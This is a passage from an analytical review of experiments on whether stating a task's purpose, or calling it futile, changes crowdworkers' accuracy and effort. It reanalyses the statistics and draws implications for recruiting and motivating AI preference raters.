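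Checks may also have hidden some of the benefit of stating a purpose. Burbano and Chiles gave some workers a message about the employer's ethical or environmental values. It reduced misconduct among workers who weren't told about monitoring, but added very little among those who were. They suggest that the threat of monitoring eroded the trust such a message depends on. Chandler and Kapelner warned the purpose group about rejected work in a quiz just before the first image. If stating a purpose works the way those values messages did, it might have improved accuracy more without that warning. However, a message about an employer's values is only loosely comparable to a statement of what the work is for.

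### Whether the discard group felt the work was pointless

People in the discard group rated the task's meaning at 3.44 out of 5, only slightly below the no-context group's 3.54. Chandler and Kapelner acknowledge that the discard frame may not have had its intended effect. The message said the labels would be discarded because the employer was testing a system, and helping with a test gives the work some purpose. If the workers did not find the task especially pointless, a frame that convinced them it was might have caused a loss larger than 7.2 points. It would also be more likely that the loss that did occur came from the lack of checks on their work than from a sense that the work was pointless.

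But the ratings are weak evidence. Only people who completed an image, stayed until payment and chose to answer the survey gave one, so those who disliked the discard message most may be missing. The survey question was also about whether the task seemed more meaningful than the average Mechanical Turk job, and clicking on unexplained objects had little meaning even without the discard message. The ratings may have missed a difference between the groups, because one person in the purpose group apologised that his mouse was too sensitive to click accurately, and nobody in the discard group left a similar comment.

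Some workers in the no-context group guessed what the task was about. One assumed that the objects were cells, and another suggested hiring Mechanical Turk workers for similar work in pathology. Such guesses make the effect of stating a purpose look smaller than it would on a task whose use nobody could guess. They could also make the loss from the discard message look larger, since people who suspect that they are helping medicine may be more disappointed to learn that their labels will be thrown away. The comparison is still realistic for preference raters, who are also likely to guess what their labels are for.

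### The people who left

Chandler and Kapelner could measure accuracy only for people who completed an image, and fewer did so in the discard group. They presume that those who left would have done far worse work than those who stayed. If so, telling workers that their labels would be discarded reduced accuracy by more than the measured difference, because some of the careless workers in that group left before their accuracy could be measured.

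Nobody tested that presumption, and the Lego experiment gave some reason to doubt it. But a simple calculation shows that departures could not have produced the whole loss. Out of every 100 recruits, 76.2 completed an image in the no-context group and 72.3 in the discard group. Assume that the discard frame drove away the missing 3.9 and persuaded nobody to stay. Even if all of them would have marked every cell perfectly, the discard group's worker average would have been

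(72.3 × 61.4 + 3.9 × 100) / 76.2 = 63.4 per cent,

which is still below the no-context group's 65.1. If they would instead have marked only 30 per cent of cells precisely, the average would have been 59.8 per cent, and the loss would grow from 3.7 to 5.3 points. The calculation ignores sampling error, but it makes it likely that some of the people who stayed took less care.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to the purpose frame, which kept about 4.4 extra workers per 100 recruits. If those workers were less careful than the rest, they lowered the purpose group's average accuracy, and the estimates understate the frame's effect on the other workers' accuracy.

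The loss in the discard group also seems to have come mostly from sloppier clicking, with little of the cheating seen in the Spanish letter experiment. The software barred anyone who found 20 per cent of the cells or fewer on three images, a rule the workers did not know about. This rarely happened, and no more often in one group than in another.

### Mechanical Turk since then

Workers on Mechanical Turk seem to pay less attention now than when Chandler and Kapelner published their experiment in 2013. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people on three platforms 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Connect and Prolific, people who agreed with one statement usually disagreed with its opposite. On Mechanical Turk, more than 96 per cent of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning that people who agreed with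 one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Common attention checks did not solve the problem.

Raters who answer without reading the instructions will not notice a statement of what their labels are for or that the labels will be discarded. Chandler and Kapelner's workers had to watch a video and pass a quiz before they could start, which made the message hard to miss. The same message in a sentence at the top of a page of instructions would probably have less effect on raters who don't read.

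## Two experiments in which a stated purpose raised accuracy

In the tumour-cell experiment, a stated purpose led people to do more work, with no clear gain in accuracy. In two other experiments, the reported gains in accuracy were around 10 points or more. In one, workers on Mechanical Turk counted malaria parasites. In the other, volunteers described photographs of Kenyan grazing land after reading that their answers would help to improve machine-learning algorithms, which is close to telling raters that their labels will train an AI. Each experiment has a serious weakness. Nine people did half of the parasite counting, and the volunteers decided whether to take part after reading the purpose.

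### Counting parasites for a non-profit or a drug company

Earlier research had found that higher pay makes online workers more willing to accept a task and faster at finishing it, but does not improve their results. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, suspected that a reason to care about the task might improve them. Some workers read that they were counting parasites for a non-profit organisation, and others that they were counting them for a drug company. The organisation's name appeared in the task in both cases. Workers earned nothing, 3 cents or 10 cents per assignment, which made six groups. The table shows each group's average accuracy.

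| Pay per assignment | Non-profit | Drug company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.71 | +0.12 |
| 3 cents | 0.83 | 0.66 | +0.17 |
| 10 cents | 0.73 | 0.75 | −0.02 |

Accuracy averaged about 0.80 for the non-profit and 0.71 for the drug company across the three pay levels. It varied less with pay, averaging 0.77 for unpaid work, 0.75 at 3 cents and 0.74 at 10 cents.

Rogstadius and colleagues conclude that a helpful purpose can improve the quality of work. They also report that purpose and pay reinforced each other, whereas earlier writers had warned that pay can crowd out the wish to help. The accuracy figures fit this pattern of reinforcement only up to 3 cents. The non-profit's advantage grew from 12 points to 17 at that rate but was gone at 10 cents.

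Like the data-entry experiment in Hangzhou, this one did not include a group given no context, so the drug company may have lowered accuracy as much as the non-profit raised it. This matters for a company that trains AI models, because its raters may learn that their labels make AI safer but also know that they are working for a business. If the result came mostly from people's reluctance to help a business, it would be a poor guide to what a statement about safety could achieve.

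### Nine workers and half of the assignments

Nine of the 158 workers completed about half of the 1,030 assignments. The analysis treated every assignment as independent, although a worker who is wrong about what a parasite looks like will repeat the mistake on every image.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For labels that come in clusters, a standard formula is

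effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ), where m = Σnᵢ² / n.

Here n is the total number of assignments and nᵢ is the number that worker *i* completed. The quantity m is an average number of assignments per worker, weighted toward the busiest workers. The correlation ρ measures how similar one worker's assignments are in accuracy. It is 0 if they are no more similar than assignments by different workers, and 1 if they are all equally accurate. When ρ is 1, the formula reduces to n² / Σnᵢ².

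The published counts are enough to work out a limit. Half of 1,030 is 515. Nine workers sharing 515 assignments equally would have done about 57 each, and the other 149 would have done about 3.5 each. The sum of squares is then

515² / 9 + 515² / 149 ≈ 29,470 + 1,780 = 31,250,

and the effective sample is 1,030² / 31,250, or about 34. Any less equal division within either set of workers would make the sum of squares larger and the effective sample smaller, so 34 is the most it could be if each worker's assignments were fully alike. That is far below even the number of workers, because the nine busiest count for so much of the average.

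Reducing the effective sample from 1,030 to 34 makes standard errors at least 5.5 times as large. A difference between groups would then have to be nearly 11 times its unadjusted standard error to remain significant at the 5 per cent level. The table shows how this would change a p-value of 0.001 calculated as if the assignments were independent.

| Correlation within a worker, ρ | Largest possible effective sample | What a p-value of 0.001 becomes, at best |
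|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,030 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 262 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 105 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 34 | 0.55 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a very strong result doubtful. The true correlation was probably higher, judging by the tumour-cell data. Chandler and Kapelner's clustered standard error for the effect of purpose on accuracy was 1.7 points. If they had treated the roughly 8,500 images in the two groups as independent, it would have been about half a point. That difference implies a correlation well above one half. Counting parasites is a different task, and some images may be hard for everybody, which would lower the correlation. But the reported significance would hold only if the correlation were very low.

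A single busy worker could also have shifted a whole group's average. If the assignments were spread evenly over the six groups, each group had about 172, and a worker who did 57 of them supplied a third. If that worker averaged 0.50 and everyone else in a non-profit group averaged 0.83, the group's average would fall to 0.72, about the same as for the drug company.

That makes it hard to interpret the missing advantage at 10 cents. Pay may have displaced the wish to help, or 10 cents may have attracted people who cared less about the cause, but the pattern could also be chance. If workers differed about as much as the tumour-cell workers did, and each worker was equally accurate on every assignment, every difference between a non-profit group and its drug-company counterpart would have a standard error of about 12 points. Differences of 12, 17 and −2 would then be compatible with a steady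 advantage of 9 points at every pay level, and also with no advantage. The purpose may well have made people count more carefully, but 1,030 assignments are much weaker evidence for it than they appear. Averaging each worker's accuracy first, and then comparing workers, would have been a fairer test.

### One sentence about machine learning

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, ran their experiment on Zooniverse, a website where more than a million registered volunteers help scientists classify images. Volunteers receive no pay or formal credit and cannot see one another's answers. In the experiment, they answered six questions about each of 1,061 photographs that livestock herders had taken in northern Kenya: whether it showed green grass, trees, shrubs or animals, whether it was a picture of rangeland, and whether it was a poor picture.

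Zooniverse emailed 3,300 randomly chosen volunteers, sending 1,100 of them a link to each of three private project pages. The emails were the same except for one sentence. The email for the purpose page told volunteers that their contributions "will help the advancement of crowd science and machine-learning algorithms". The email for the labour page told them that they would replace paid student assistants and save the researchers hours of work. The email for the control page had neither sentence. The project pages repeated the added sentences, and no volunteer knew that there were several versions.

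According to *Research as Leisure*, a working draft by Lyons and Zhang (2018), all three pages, including the control, said that the project was meant to improve knowledge of the conditions facing herders. The control page therefore gave some context too, and the sentence about machine learning added a further purpose to a project that already had a good one.

Altogether 197 people took part. To score their answers, Lyons and Zhang each classified all the photographs, and for grass, trees and shrubs they also had the herders' answers. They kept only the questions on which these reference answers agreed. A classification counted as fully accurate if all six answers were right. The table combines accuracy figures from the article with volume figures from the draft, which covers the same 197 people.

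| | Control page | Purpose page | Labour page |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 61 | 72 | 64 |
| Images classified per person | 18.6 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Fully accurate classifications | 35% | 49% | 45% |
| p-value for accuracy, against control | | 0.03 | 0.155 |

People shown the sentence about machine learning were 14 points more accurate and classified 37 per cent fewer images each, but their total time on the task was unchanged. In the draft's weighted count, people on the control page produced 6.6 fully accurate classifications each, and people on the purpose page produced 6.5. The purpose page therefore reduced the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of right ones.

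These p-values do not seem to have the flaw that undermines the malaria result. A 14-point difference with a p-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is plausible if each person counted once. Treating every scored image as independent, as the draft did, would have given a standard error of about 4 points. The draft also reported different accuracy figures, possibly because it averaged over images and the article averaged over people. Its figures were 45.5 per cent on the control page, 55.0 on the purpose page and 46.5 on the labour page. The purpose page's advantage over the control page is 14 points in the article and 9.5 in the draft. The labour page's advantage is 10 points in the article but only 1 in the draft, so there is little reason to rely on it.

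The result for the purpose page is still only moderately strong. When Lyons and Zhang (2016) registered the trial, they planned to email 31,000 people and expected about 3,100 to contribute, about 16 times the number who did. They listed the number of contributors, the number of contributions from each, and the quality of those contributions as their main outcomes. Comparing each of the two added sentences with the control page on all three outcomes makes six tests. A p-value of 0.03 is more likely to turn up by chance in one of six tests than in a single test, and a strict correction would require a value below 0.01.

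Accuracy was hard to define, even for simple questions about photographs. In the draft, only 805 of about 2,500 classifications could be scored on all six questions, because the references disagreed or had no clear answer for the rest. People most often got the question about picture quality wrong, and the only reference for that question was the researchers' own opinion. A volunteer who has just read about machine learning might think harder about which pictures are too blurred for a computer to use and call more of them poor, which would be label shift rather than greater care. Label shift cannot explain the whole improvement, because volunteers who saw the purpose page were also more accurate when scored against the herders' answers alone (75 per cent, compared with 67 on the control page), and the herders did not rate picture quality.

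### Whether the sentence changed the work or the workers

Lyons and Zhang suggest that the added sentences changed who took part. Volunteers have to guess how useful a project is and how well it suits them. A sentence about the project's value persuades some who guessed too low to join, and puts off others who guessed too high or hoped for a different kind of project. The people who remain suit the task better, so they pay more attention to each image. On this account, accuracy can rise without anyone becoming more careful.

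The 61 people on the control page and the 72 on the purpose page could have been very different kinds of people, even though the groups were similar in size, because few of those invited took part. The share was about 6 per cent going by the article's figure of 3,300 emails, or below 1 per cent going by the draft's figure of around 10,000 emails for each page.

Selection alone could produce the 14 points, though, only if the mix of volunteers changed a good deal. If careful volunteers get 60 per cent of classifications fully right and hasty ones get 20 per cent, the share of careful volunteers would have to rise from three in eight on the control page to nearly three in four on the purpose page.

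The click counts in the draft give some support to this explanation. Both added sentences led more people to click the link in the email, particularly the one about machine learning, but a smaller share of those who clicked went on to classify anything. The sentence evidently attracted some people who looked at the task and left, so it influenced who arrived and who stayed.

The survey evidence is weaker, and most of it concerns the labour page. Between 39 and 48 per cent of the participants on each page answered a questionnaire. Respondents on the labour page spent less time on Zooniverse than those on the control page, and were less likely to say that they volunteered because of their skills or to have worked in science. Respondents on the purpose page resembled the control group on all three points. The only clear difference the draft reports between those two groups is that 77 per cent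 of respondents on the purpose page were women, compared with 47 per cent on the control page. With about 30 answers per page and a long list of characteristics, this difference could be due to chance.

The other explanation is that the same kinds of people came to each page and those who had read about machine learning worked more carefully. The volume figures fit this explanation, since people who spent the same total time on 11.8 images as on 18.6 would spend over 50% longer on each. But when Lyons and Zhang measured time per image directly, the statistically significant increase they reported was on the labour page. The direct evidence for greater care on the purpose page is therefore about as weak as the evidence for a different set of volunteers.

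Lyons and Zhang acknowledge that their design cannot separate the sentence's effect on who took part from its effect on how those people worked. The sentence appeared in the invitation, before anyone had agreed to take part, and the researchers knew nothing about the people who declined. The 14-point gain therefore combines both effects. Separating them would require sending everyone the same invitation, then showing the sentence to a random half of those who had already started.

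Whether a stated purpose attracts more careful raters or makes the usual raters more careful matters more for preference labels than for classifications, because preference labels often record the rater's own opinion. Suppose a sentence about AI safety attracts careful people who also worry about AI more than most. Their labels would be more consistent, and a reward model trained on them would favour more cautious answers than one trained on the usual raters' labels. If the sentence instead made the usual raters more careful, the developer would get the improvement without changing whose opinions the labels recorded.

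### Why purpose raised volume in one experiment and accuracy in the others

The extra motivation led the paid tumour-cell workers to do more work, but it apparently made the parasite counters and the Zooniverse volunteers more accurate.

A limit on how accurate people could be does not clearly explain the difference. The tumour-cell workers found 91 per cent of cells by the lenient measure, which left little room for improvement. But on Chandler and Kapelner's strict measure, the middle half of the scores ran from 55 to 80 per cent, about the same range as the accuracy figures in the malaria experiment, where purpose did appear to help. Still, the strict measure depended on a steady hand and a good mouse as well as on care, so workers who were already trying hard might have been unable to click more precisely when told they were helping cancer research. The discard group's loss of accuracy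 does not show that workers could have done better.

Pay is a more promising explanation. Someone who earns money for each image and thinks the work is worthwhile has two reasons to do another one. A volunteer earns nothing by going faster. If volunteers have a fixed amount of time to give, as the unchanged totals on Zooniverse suggest, extra motivation can only go into doing each image better. The malaria figures partly fit this idea, because the non-profit's advantage appeared when pay was nothing or 3 cents but not when it was 10 cents. However, that pattern rests on a handful of busy workers. Pay per item is also hard to compare across tasks. Within the tumour-cell experiment, pay fell as workers labelled more images, so if low pay lets purpose improve accuracy, the benefit should have grown as they went on. The published averages do not separate early images from late ones within each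 group, but the original data could be split this way.

Evidence is mixed on whether volunteers are more careful than paid workers, which would make them more likely to respond to a purpose with care. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of research on online work, cites an experiment in which volunteers were slower than paid workers but produced results of similar or higher quality. In *Exploring applications of crowdsourcing to cryo-EM*, however, Bruggemann, Lander and Su (2018) asked people to mark protein particles in electron-microscope images, first as paid workers on Mechanical Turk and then as unpaid volunteers on Zooniverse. Individual volunteers were less accurate, mainly because many submitted images with few or no particles marked. The researchers attribute this to the difference in incentives.

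Bruggemann and colleagues compensated for carelessness by giving each image to five volunteers and keeping every particle that any of them marked. This works when careless volunteers miss particles, because a blank image adds nothing to the combined set. But a careless preference label is still a vote for one of the two answers, and it counts as much as a careful one. Volunteers who know they are helping science can evidently still be careless, so lack of pay alone cannot explain the higher accuracy on Lyons and Zhang's purpose page.

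The timing of the message could explain the disagreement even if pay made no difference. Workers in Chandler and Kapelner's tumour-cell experiment learned what the job was for only after accepting it, and most of them stayed whether or not they were told a purpose, so the purpose could do little to change who did the work. On Zooniverse, volunteers read the purpose in the invitation, and more than nine in ten of them declined. If a stated purpose mainly attracts careful people rather than making people more careful, it should raise accuracy on Zooniverse and leave it almost unchanged in the tumour-cell experiment, which is what happened. A company would then benefit from mentioning AI safety when it advertises for raters, but would gain little accuracy by adding the same message to the instructions of raters it already employs.

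## Trials in which a good cause did little or backfired

The gains in accuracy from stating a purpose came from a few busy parasite counters and 197 Zooniverse volunteers. In trials of motivating messages on much larger groups of online workers, one message raised output by less than a bonus of a cent or two did, others lowered output, and one apparently led more workers to cheat.

### A request to try hard, and a bonus of two cents

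Most experiments test one kind of message on one task, which makes it hard to compare the effects of messages and payments. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) compared 18 treatments on the same task, using 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers. Everyone earned a flat $1 for pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, and scored a point for each pair of presses. Only one paragraph of the instructions differed between groups. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the scores of the others. The table gives eight of the treatments.

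| What the paragraph offered or asked | Average score | Change from no bonus | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,521 | | Shown to forecasters |
| 40 cents extra, whatever the score | 1,602 | +5% | 1,709 |
| No bonus, but a request to try hard | 1,740 | +14% | 1,757 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | +24% | 1,657 |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,907 | +25% | 1,894 |
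| 10 cents to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,918 | +26% | 1,997 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | +33% | Shown to forecasters |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | +43% | Shown to forecasters |

To convey that the work mattered, the researchers' message said they were interested in how fast people press keys, and ended "please try as hard as you can". This was a weak statement of purpose because it named no cause and nobody who would benefit. It also asked for effort directly, and that request alone could have produced the 219-point gain.

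A bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points raised scores by 362 points, although a typical worker earned only a cent or two from it. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, worth about 20 cents to each worker, raised them by 508 points. Money worked well only when it depended on the score. The unconditional 40 cents added just 81 points, less than the request did without extra pay. This roughly fits the model of the rater's choice, in which a flat payment gives someone who has already started no reason to work harder.

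The Red Cross treatments were the closest to a good cause. Workers raised about 19 cents each for the charity in one group and about $1.90 each in the other, but the two groups' scores were almost the same. DellaVigna and Pope conclude that people enjoyed helping but paid little attention to how much they helped. If raters are similar, telling them that their labels will protect millions of people may motivate them no more than telling them that the labels will help somebody.

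The academics forecast the effect of the request to try hard almost exactly, but the published literature was less accurate. DellaVigna and Pope found five earlier papers that compared a message about the importance of a task with no message. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations when the papers were weighted by precision and 0.80 when they were weighted by citations. The effect in their own experiment was 0.31, so someone who knew only the most cited studies would expect far too much from telling workers that their work matters.

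All of these figures describe volume. A wrong key press simply earned no point, so the experiment had no separate measure of accuracy.

### Praise, and a livelier account of the same purpose

Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, in *How (not) to motivate online workers*, measured volume and accuracy separately in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, about 2,700 workers spent ten minutes typing short fragments of an old Latin text from pictures. Each earned $2, and some earned another 1 or 5 cents per fragment. Before starting, a third of the workers read that the employer was happy they had chosen to work for it and that they had an "impressive approval rate", meaning past employers had accepted nearly all their work. Another third read a request to submit at least 25 fragments.

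Workers with no bonus and no message typed 22.3 fragments on average. Praise lowered output by 1.2 fragments, or about 5 per cent (p = 0.006). Asking for 25 fragments did not significantly change the average. Each bonus raised output by about 1.4 fragments, even though one paid five times as much per fragment as the other. The typed text differed from the correct text by about 1.8 per cent, and neither the messages nor the bonuses changed that figure significantly.

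The praise in the experiment by Fest and colleagues was for earlier work, mostly for other employers, so it gave workers no sign that anyone would look at what they did next. The acknowledged students at MIT, by contrast, had seen someone look over the sheets they had just finished. Fest and colleagues suggest that output may have fallen because praise made workers feel they no longer needed to try, put them under pressure, or made them self-conscious. The experiment did not test which of these explanations was correct.

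The second experiment had more to do with purpose. Its 1,800 workers typed out letters from the archives of the Frick Collection, an art museum in New York, to help preserve them and make them searchable. Every group learned this. The plain version said that each fragment would become "one more data point" and that the work would help preserve knowledge of past events. A livelier version compared the fragments to puzzle pieces and told workers that they could "bring history to life". Two more groups read these same versions, one each, with an added paragraph that set a target of 34 fragments and expressed confidence that workers could reach it.

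Workers who read the plain version typed about 29.3 fragments. The lively version reduced this by 1.7 (p = 0.027), and adding the target to the plain version had no detectable effect. Workers who read the lively version with the target typed 2.0 more fragments than those who read the plain version alone (p = 0.014). Accuracy again stayed the same.

Fest and colleagues speculate that workers found the lively version of the message artificial when it lacked a concrete target, but they did not ask workers what they thought of it. The same phrases lowered output in one setting and raised it in another, so it would be hard to predict from wording alone how a lively message will affect raters. Every group learned the purpose, so the experiment did not test whether stating it was better than leaving it out.

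The best message produced a gain of about 7 per cent, similar to the 6 per cent gain from the 1-cent bonus in the Latin experiment. That bonus cost the employer about 24 cents per worker. The comparison is rough because the texts and the flat fees differed.

Fest and colleagues recruited another 400 workers for the Latin task and told them that approval was automatic and nobody would check for typing errors before paying them. These workers were about as accurate as those who had not been told this. If removing checks does little harm by itself, more of the tumour-cell discard group's loss of accuracy may be due to the pointlessness of the work than the experiments on monitoring suggested.

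This may not hold for preference raters. Fest and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 500 approved tasks and a 98 per cent approval rate, who may be unusually conscientious. Typing a line carelessly also saves little time, whereas finding the exact centre of 90 cells takes patience. A rater comparing two answers can save nearly all of the effort by clicking on one without reading them.

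### An employer's donation and its workers' cheating

Some employers advertise their good works rather than the purpose of the task. List and Momeni (2021) tested the effect of this on more than 1,500 workers in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. Some workers read that the firm donated to UNICEF education programmes, in an amount equal to a percentage of its wage bill. Such messages increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24 per cent. If 20 in every 100 workers would have shirked anyway, about 25 would do so after reading about the donation.

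List and Momeni attribute the increase to moral licensing, in which a good deed makes a later lapse feel permitted. People who work for a generous firm may feel that they have already done some good by taking the job, so they can cut a corner and still think of themselves as decent.

If this is right, a message that credits workers for the donation should do more harm than one that credits the firm. The results seem to fit, but they don't show that the wording made the difference. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports that an earlier version of List and Momeni's paper found a significant effect only when the firm said it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". The main results, without those words, were not significant. If one message raised shirking by 10 points and the other by 6, each with a standard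 error of 4.5, only the first effect would be significant, but the difference between them would be less than one standard error.

Burbano and Chiles found the opposite effect in a job that made lying easy. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to make market-research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls had taken place. Workers who read about the employer's social responsibility falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honour code reduced false reports by 0.54 calls. Neither measure reduced false claims for bonuses. The results for values messages in the researchers' later website experiment were in the same direction.

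The evidence on workers' feelings is mixed. In a survey of roughly 200 full-time employees about a hypothetical version of the job, reading about a responsible employer did not make people more likely to feel that they themselves were doing good. Those who did feel that way were less likely to say they would lie, the opposite of what moral licensing predicts. But among the Mechanical Turk workers, people who said they volunteered for charities misreported more, which is consistent with moral licensing. Both findings are correlations that rely on self-reports, so neither is conclusive.

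Moral licensing is therefore a possible side effect of a message about an employer's generosity, but evidently not a general one. It may depend on whether the good deed is separate from the work. UNICEF would receive its donation however carelessly a given worker did the job, so the worker could take the credit and then shirk. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the Red Cross received more only if the worker scored more, and effort rose by a quarter. In the tumour-cell trial, labelling the cells was itself the good deed, and accuracy did not measurably fall despite the praise in the video. This is only a plausible explanation, because the trials differed in many other ways and no experiment has varied this feature alone.

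An employer's generosity can also lead people to do more unpaid work. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, paid 568 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents to copy ten pieces of information from a website, then offered them up to 20 more without pay. Workers who had read about the employer's charitable giving did significantly more of the unpaid entries. On Elance, a platform for longer and better-paid freelance jobs, the effect was only marginally significant, and only after adjustment for other characteristics. A follow-up survey experiment suggested that reading about the giving made people feel closer to the employer, especially if they had felt distant before. This may explain the weaker result on Elance, where freelancers already talk to their clients. Raters who reach an AI company through an outside platform are probably about as distant from it as the Mechanical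 Turk workers were from their employer. But the number of extra entries measures only the quantity of work.

### Calling the labels "safety work"

These trials suggest that it matters how a company presents its labelling as "safety work". It might tell raters that it is devoted to safe AI. Like the UNICEF donation, that message is about the employer, and it would be true whether or not a rater read the answers. It might thank raters for making AI safer by joining the project, which credits them before they have done anything. Or it might tell them that a chatbot will learn from each choice, and that a careless choice could teach it to give a dangerous answer. Only the last message ties the good deed to the care taken over each label, so it seems the least likely to license carelessness.

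Raters also have to believe the claim. In Burbano and Chiles's survey, the message about social responsibility worked only on people who thought the employer was doing good. A rater who is told that the job is safety work and then spends an hour comparing answers about the history of beds has some reason to doubt it. The company could avoid this by describing the work as safety work only for comparisons in which one answer might cause harm.

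Some raters may believe the claim but dislike the cause. In *Designing Donation Incentive Contracts for Online Gig Workers*, Reggiani and Rilke (2023) offered donations to either a unifying or a polarising cause in an experiment with 944 participants. The unifying cause attracted more workers and made them more productive. Burbano and Chiles also cite research in which a clash between a worker's values and an employer's reduced motivation and the quality of work. Few people would object to helping find tumours, but AI safety could be more divisive, because some raters may regard it as censorship and others may distrust any company that builds AI. If those raters leave or stop trying, the labels will more heavily reflect the views of people who share the company's outlook.

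Because preference labels are hard to check, the same message could do more good or more harm on them than on work with known answers. A rater who feels permitted to slack can do so at little risk, while one who feels a duty to the employer may be careful even when no check requires it. The typing experiments cannot show whether good or harm is more likely, because their workers made few errors to begin with.

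A company may also call labelling "safety work" to lower pay rather than to improve quality. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, found that online workers asked for less pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility. Raters who discover that "safety work" pays less than ordinary labelling may conclude that the company chose the name to save money.

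## Learning afterwards that the work was futile

In the tumour-cell experiment, workers in the discard group knew before they started that their labels would be thrown away. A rater on a real project would more likely find out later, after the company had cancelled the model or dropped part of the dataset. The news could not make the finished labels worse, but it could change how the rater treats the next job. One field experiment tested this after a real project failure.

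### An archive that closed

A university had collected companies' business reports for decades without cataloguing them. It hired 140 assistants for half a day each to make an inventory, believing the collection was unique and would be valuable to researchers. The inventory showed that the collection was patchy and some reports were in bad condition. Older reports were also increasingly available online, so the managing director dissolved the archive.

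Chadi, Jeworrek and Mertins (2017), in *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared*, used the cancellation. About a week after the job, they invited the assistants to complete an online questionnaire for a fixed fee, and 102 took part. The first section covered their background, their personality and the archive job, and completing it was enough to earn the whole fee.

The second section began with one of three messages, assigned at random. One group read a reminder that the inventory was meant to create a database for research. Another read that the data had attracted little interest and that the work had been largely futile. The third read that the work had been futile for its original purpose but that the data were useful for research in personnel economics, which studies how employers pay and motivate people.

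Everyone then saw up to 48 repetitive questions asking for judgements about the workplace, to support ongoing research. They could stop at any point without losing money, so the number they answered indicates how willing they were to keep working. Before starting, they rated how strongly they felt various emotions, from 1 (hardly or not at all) to 5 (very). The table gives the averages.

| | Original purpose | Futile | New purpose |
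|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, out of 48 | 18.47 | 13.88 | 22.37 |
| Disappointed | 1.44 | 1.85 | 1.21 |
| Replaceable | 1.44 | 1.92 | 1.57 |
| Shocked | 1.36 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| Upset | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.32 |

This design avoids a problem in the tumour-cell experiment, where the discard message also implied that nobody would check the work. Here, all three groups received the same pay whatever they answered, so a change in checking cannot explain the differences.

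People who learned that their work had been futile answered 4.6 fewer questions than those reminded of its original purpose, a difference of about a quarter. This difference was not statistically significant among all 102 people, even though Chadi and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach.

The experiment was too small to show that the message had no effect. Suppose each group had 34 people and the number of questions answered had a standard deviation of 16, which is plausible when people can answer anywhere from 0 to 48. The difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 3.9 questions. If the message really reduced output by 4.6 questions, a one-sided test would detect the effect only about a third of the time.

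As in the data-entry experiment in Hangzhou, every group received a message, so encouragement from the reminder may account for part of the 4.6-question gap.

### People who replied at once

The effects were clearer among the 81 people who replied within a few days. The other 21 replied only after a final call, and the messages did not seem to affect them. *Arbeit ohne Sinn gefährdet die Produktivität* (Jeworrek, 2017), a German summary of the experiment, gives an average of 10.62 questions answered for the latecomers and 20.32 for the early repliers. If the latecomers were spread evenly across the groups and the messages made no difference to them, the drop in the early group must have been about 5.8 questions.

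People decided when to reply before they saw any of the messages, so the messages cannot have influenced who was late. But setting the latecomers aside weakens the claim. Researchers can divide 102 people in many ways, such as by age, sex or personality, and chance alone will make the effect look stronger in some groups. A split made after seeing the data therefore needs confirmation in a new sample. There were also only about seven latecomers per message, too few to show that they were unaffected. Jeworrek suggests that the latecomers may have felt less loyal to the employer or been less interested in working for it again, but also that some may just have been on holiday.

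Keeping all 102 people and adjusting for late replies would be more convincing than dropping the latecomers. Each extra latecomer in a group of 34 lowers the group's average by about 0.3 questions, so an uneven split of latecomers between groups could have hidden part of the effect or exaggerated it. The journal's page for *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared* includes the data, so anyone can try this adjustment.

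Jeworrek's institute made a more confident claim in a press release, *Meaningless Work Threatens Employees’ Job Performance*, saying that learning a finished job was meaningless "significantly threatens employees' motivation for future tasks". The full sample supports only the weaker claim that such news probably reduces the effort people volunteer, and the size of the reduction remains very uncertain.

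If the difference between early and late repliers is real, it matters to a company that invites former raters back. The people who accept quickly are probably the ones it most wants, and news that their earlier labels were wasted would discourage them the most.

### Disappointment, goodwill and expectations

Negative emotions do not seem to explain the drop. The futile group did report more disappointment, shock and upset, and felt more replaceable, but all four feelings were weak, averaging less than 2 out of 5. People who reported none of them also answered fewer questions after learning that their work had been futile. A company that watched only for complaints could therefore miss a loss of motivation.

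Two other explanations fit the results better. One is that people may have felt the employer had treated them badly and withdrawn some goodwill. Chadi and colleagues found stronger responses among people inclined to repay good or bad treatment in kind, which supports this explanation.

Alternatively, people may have concluded that the next task would be wasted too. In the new-purpose group, the more trusting people answered an average of 29.57 questions and the less trusting about 20. Jeworrek suggests that the less trusting people doubted the new purpose and expected the questions to be equally pointless. The researchers measured trust by how much money people sent to another player in a game where the money tripled on the way and the recipient decided how much to send back. Still, 20 is well above the futile group's average of 13.88, so the new purpose may have helped the less trusting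 people as well. The comparison also splits a group of only about 34 people.

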